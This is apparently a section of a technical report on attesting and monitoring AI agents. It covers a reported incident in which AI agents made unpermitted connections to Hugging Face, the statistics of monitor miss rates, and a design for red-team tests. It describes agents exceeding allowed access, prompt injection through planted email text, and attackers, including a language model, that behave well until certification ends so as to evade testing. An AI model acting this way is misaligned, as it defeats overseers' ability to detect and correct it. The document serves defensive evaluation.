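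Signed records of actions might have shown more if they had covered all network traffic from the test machines, not only calls through a tool gateway. They would then have included connections to Hugging Face that no task permitted. The messages between agents could still have been missed, because each of the 1,200 separate session records could look unremarkable on its own. Someone would have had to compare the records, as AEGIS does.

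Better records could have shortened the response. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Ordinary logs could have served OpenAI almost as well as signed ones, unless the agents could edit them. Signatures would have helped Hugging Face and outside investigators more, because they could have checked OpenAI's account without relying entirely on its word.

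None of this evidence would have stopped the intrusion by itself. A rule that blocked every connection not on a short list could have, if it had covered the route the agents found. A monitor that suspended agents after a violation might have limited the damage, though hundreds of agents can do a lot before a monitor reacts.

Requiring attestation, as the bank does, would not have protected Hugging Face either. The bank refuses any payment request that comes without a quote, but an intruder looks for an entrance that doesn't require one. Even if Hugging Face had required a quote at every entrance, OpenAI's machines might have supplied a genuine one, and Hugging Face would still have needed a rule that these agents were not allowed in.

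## What the tests show about sustained attack at scale

The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days and involved about 700 agents. Researchers have tested agent attestation on a much smaller scale. The table compares five evaluations. AEGIS checks agents' actions against a policy, Omega measures agents inside a confidential virtual machine, Proof-of-Guardrail signs single responses, Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI) compares an agent's set-up with approved values, and Proof of Execution records actions.

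| System | Attacks | Trials | Could the attacker adapt? | Any attack on the hardware? | Most agents tested | Real or simulated scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS (Li and colleagues) | 4 kinds | 12 | No | No | 500 | Attacks on one real server; 500 agents only in a controlled study of overhead |
| Omega (Bodea and colleagues) | 5 kinds | 1,000 with the policy on | No | No | 10,000 | Attacks on one real server with mock tools; 10,000 agents only in a simulation of scheduling |
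| Proof-of-Guardrail (Jin and colleagues) | 3 kinds of tampering | 210 | No | No | 1 | One real enclave |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | 14 kinds | Up to 75 per attack | No | No | 40, with at most 10 in the attack tests | Simulation in a single process |
| Proof of Execution (Rhodes and Kang) | 4 kinds of tampering | 40,000 | No | No | 50 parallel tasks | One desktop computer |

In all five tests, the researchers fixed the attacks in advance, so no attacker could learn from a failure and try something else. Four searches of arXiv, where most of this research first appears, found no test of a complete attested-agent system under prolonged attack by someone who could adapt. The searches did not cover company reports or news, so such a test may exist elsewhere.

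### Checking the code and measuring the monitor

The trial counts in the table are not comparable. Proof-of-Guardrail's 210 trials and most of Proof of Execution's 40,000 only test whether the programmers implemented hashes and signatures correctly, since a document with a changed byte has a negligible chance of passing a sound signature check.

Implementation tests are more useful when they target checks that the programmers forgot. *CATP* (2026), an evaluation of a system that authorises local agents and records their actions, found that a verifier lacking five comparisons between fields accepted validly signed records with inconsistent contents. For instance, a record for the invoice agent might contain one payee in the approval and another in the payment. Changing random bytes would never expose this fault, because every changed record would fail the signature check first.

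*A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a similar discovery in open-source software for building verifiers. Running the appraisal from end to end revealed a flaw involving the nonce that is supposed to show that evidence is fresh.

Only experience with attacks can show how often AEGIS would notice a hijacked agent, because no mathematical result guarantees that such an agent will open a forbidden file or contact an unapproved address. Omega's results rest partly on mathematical guarantees and partly on evidence from attacks. A correct policy engine will always refuse a prohibited call, but only experience can show whether the policy prohibits the call that the next attacker wants to make.

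Logs also need both kinds of test. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers added 28 omissions and fabrications to the log an agent's harness kept about itself. The log's hash chain flagged none of them, although the hashes were correct, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

### How much a perfect score proves

If a monitor misses a fraction p of attacks, the chance that it catches n independent attacks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate, the same formula as for replay checks of a remote model:

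upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent trials without a miss | The miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 28 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

AEGIS caught each of the four kinds of attack in all three trials. Even if those trials were independent, the results would be compatible with a miss rate as high as 63% for each kind. Pooling all 12 trials lowers that limit to 22%, but only if the four kinds are a random sample of what attackers do, and Li and colleagues chose them to illustrate their threat model.

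The trials were also nearly identical. Each repetition ran the same attack, launched about halfway through a reporting window, and the median delays for the four attacks differed by only 0.14 milliseconds. Repeating a script shows that the monitor works reliably on that script, but provides almost no evidence about a different one. In the extreme case, if someone replayed one recorded attack 1,000 times through a program that always gives the same answer, the formula would give an upper bound of 0.3%, even though the 1,000 trials provided no more information than one.

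Statisticians allow for this by estimating an effective number of trials. If a test has n trials in groups of m repetitions, and the results within a group have correlation ρ, then roughly:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

AEGIS has 12 trials (n = 12), in groups of three repetitions (m = 3). If the correlation between repetitions is 0.5, the 12 trials give about as much information as 6 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 22% to 39%. If repetitions always agree, the trials are equivalent to 4 independent ones, and the bound is 53%.

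The ATI tests show that results can cluster strongly by model. Most attacks had 15 trials on each of five models. Without ATI, one model resisted hidden instructions in 93% of its trials, while two others never did.

The outcome depended heavily on which model was running, so the 15 trials on any one model provide much less evidence than 15 independent trials would. Across all 14 attacks, ATI's checks raised the share stopped from 43% to 84%, but hidden instructions, which the checks were not designed to stop, still succeeded in about half the trials.

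False-alarm tests have the same problem. *AgentShield* (2026), which describes a detector for hijacked agents, ran 97 harmless tasks five times each, for 485 runs. With no false alarms, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be 0.6% if all 485 runs were independent, but 3% if the five runs of each task always gave the same result.

### How small rates accumulate

A monitor with a low miss rate can still fail under sustained attack. The formula for repeated injection attempts also gives the chance that a monitor with miss rate p lets through at least one of N independent attacks:

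1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. That chance is the same whether one invoice agent faces 100 fraudulent emails or 100 agents face one each, so a long attack and a large deployment raise the risk in the same way.

The formula also shows how large a test would have to be. Suppose the company wants at most a 5% chance that any of 100 attacks succeeds. The miss rate then has to be below about 0.05%, and establishing this with 95% confidence would take about 5,800 independent trials without a miss. AEGIS's 12 trials are far too few, even if we generously assume they were independent.

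As with injection attempts, the formula is only a rough guide, because real attempts are seldom independent.

Repeating checks can help the defender when an attacker has to pass every one. Zhou notes that if a substitute model passes one replay check with probability q, it passes n independent checks with probability at most qⁿ. At q = 90%, the substitute has at most about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 checks. But if the auditor asks 50 easy questions that the substitute and the original model answer identically, the substitute will pass them all.

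### An attacker who waits for the test to end

More trials do not help against an attacker who behaves well until testing stops. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves this for a broad class of tests and calculates how much harm such an attacker can do.

The analysis starts from a rate certificate, a statistical claim about how often a system does something harmful. The evaluator chooses a reference rate p₀, a higher rate q to rule out, and an error allowance β. A system whose rate of harm stays at q or above throughout the test must have at most a β chance of ever getting the certificate. One way to achieve this is to keep a running score:

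- each trial without harm adds a = ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − q));
- each harmful trial subtracts b = ln(q/p₀);
- the evaluator issues the certificate when the score reaches ln(1/β).

In one of Singh's robot simulations, p₀ was 22.5%, q was 88% and β was 0.625%. Each harmless trial therefore added 1.87 and each harmful one subtracted 1.36. The system needed a total of 5.08, so three harmless trials, which gave 5.60, were enough. Singh chose these lenient settings to study the method and does not propose them as a safety standard.

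The error guarantee resembles a limit on gambling winnings. In a game that does not favour the player, someone who starts with €1 has at most a 1 in 160 (0.625%) chance of ever reaching €160. Testing a system with a rate of q or more is like such a game, so the same limit applies. The certificate does not give the probability that the system is safe, or show that nobody has tampered with it.

Suppose an outsider can plant text in the emails that the invoice agent reads, but plants nothing during the test. Every payment, delay and log entry then has exactly the same probability as it would with no attacker, so no calculation based on those observations can distinguish the two cases, however many trials the evaluator runs. The outsider starts planting text after the evaluator has issued the certificate and stopped observing the agent.

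Let H be the number of later tasks that nobody inspects, v the rate of harm under attack, p_c the rate without an attack, and 1 − γ the minimum chance that the test certifies a system nobody is attacking. The expected number of additional harmful events is at least:

H(v − p_c)(1 − γ)

Suppose the invoice agent handles 1,000 invoices after certification and the outsider diverts 2% of them. If an honest agent would divert none and pass the test 95% of the time, the expected number of diverted payments is 19. A stricter test does not reduce this figure unless it also certifies fewer honest systems. It can also require many more trials. For another simulated robot task with a reference rate of 45%, ruling out an increase of one percentage point would take about 23,000 trials on average, compared with the 40 that Singh had planned.

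The proof assumes that the attacker can tell when certification happens, keeps access afterwards, and faces no further inspection. Attestation can protect against some of these attackers. If the bank keeps requesting quotes, a developer who installs different measured software after the test will change the measurements. Attestation does not protect against a backdoor already in the approved weights or an outsider who sends fraudulent emails.

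#### Experiments with dormant attackers

Singh tested the idea on AgentDojo's simulated banking tasks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model. All 48 test runs ended in certification. Singh then continued each run twice for four more tasks, once with an active attacker and once without. The attacker caused violations in 96 of 192 tasks. Without the attacker, 191 tasks had no violations and one timed out. Even if that task counts as a violation, the attack added 1.98 violations per four tasks, with a 95% interval of 1.67 to 2.29.

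Hiding the moment of certification may not be enough. In another experiment, a language model controlled the attack and saw only an unreliable clue before each task. The clue read "review" 80% of the time during the test and 20% afterwards. On average, the model put the probability that the test had ended at 7% during the test and 74% after it. It caused 2.07 violations per run, compared with 1.41 when the clues were random. This difference in violations is less certain than the other results, because some outcomes are missing and the difference could be zero if they were unfavorable.

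The remedy is to keep monitoring the agent after certification and withdraw permission when harm accumulates. Singh's best monitor compares observed harm with a range of possible attack rates instead of one. In 48 deployments of 24 tasks each, it cut the average number of violations from 12.00 to 3.81, even though the attacker knew its rule and could see its current score. It stopped 45 of the 48 deployments and raised no alarms in 48 other deployments that had no active attacker.

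Part of this improvement came from the agents doing less work, since the average deployment completed only about 12 of its 24 tasks. If each violation were an €18,400 payment, the company would still lose about €70,000 on average. The monitor also needs outcome records that the attacker cannot falsify. Signed logs could help provide them, but only if the logs are complete and true.

### Load without an attacker

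The two largest agent counts in the comparison come from performance studies. Li and colleagues estimated that AEGIS would add 1.10% overhead with 10 agents and 4.01% with 500. They describe these figures as trends from a controlled study, not measurements of a deployment. They would not use their central verifier design for thousands of machines.

Bodea and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents on 64 servers to measure how long requests would wait for an agent to start. The simulation used 12 hours of request data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and about a million requests. With a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent, the slowest 1% of requests waited at least 38 seconds, about 22 times as long as with containers. Omega's delays were close to those of containers. The simulation included no hijacked agents and did not test whether Omega's isolation or policies would hold at that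 size.

An attacker can also create load deliberately. AEGIS looks for covert channels between pairs of agents, and the number of pairs grows from 45 with ten agents to 124,750 with 500. Hijacked agents that touched many shared files might therefore produce more alerts than the staff could investigate. Honest agents could add false alarms, up to about 14 a day for one busy agent and almost 7,000 a day for 500 such agents.

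### A test that would tell the bank more

A more informative test would run several hundred invoice agents for months on real confidential machines, with a mock bank and mock suppliers. It would include the whole chain: the quote, the session, the signed records and the policy checks.

A test of sustained attack should use attackers who know the design, see which attempts fail and can change their methods. AgentShield's evaluation already includes attackers who know the defence. The organisers should also keep some types of attack secret until the defenders have finalised their policies and software. Otherwise a high score may only show that the defenders prepared for the attacks they knew would be in the test. To support a miss rate below 1%, the test would need about 300 substantially different attacks with no misses, rather than 300 copies of one email.

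Some test attacks should span several sessions, because a false account number that enters the agent's memory in March might redirect a payment in May. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* calls for logs that span sessions and for benchmarks with known examples of attacks and defences, without which nobody can calibrate a detector of unusual behaviour. The attackers should also choose when to start, and monitoring should continue for as long as the agents can make payments.

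Another team should control the host. On some servers, it would control the hypervisor and start-up firmware, but the processors would be fully patched. On others, it could reinstall firmware that is vulnerable to Fabricked, and the organisers would record whether the verifier refused the old version and how soon after the fix became available. A third team could have physical access to one server and try to use a stolen key to impersonate the rest.

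Ordinary work should continue throughout, including unusual but legitimate invoices, software updates and the end-of-month rush. The organisers would count legitimate payments that the system refused or delayed, because a system could stop every attack by refusing everything.

The organisers would need to define an attack's success by its effects. Zhou and colleagues point out that an agent may appear to comply with an attack without carrying it out, or cause effects that its reply does not mention. The mock bank's ledger would show whether money had moved. They should report detection separately, because a monitor may raise an alarm after the payment has gone out, or when the attack has failed.

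The organisers should publish every attempt, including missed attacks, crashes and results they could not score. ATI's designers disclose that some of their early runs may have included empty replies from the models, and that they counted nine trials without a verdict as failures to stop the attack. Such details can change a result when there are only a few dozen trials. The successful attacks would be especially useful once the affected vendors had fixed the flaws, because other teams could run them against their own systems.
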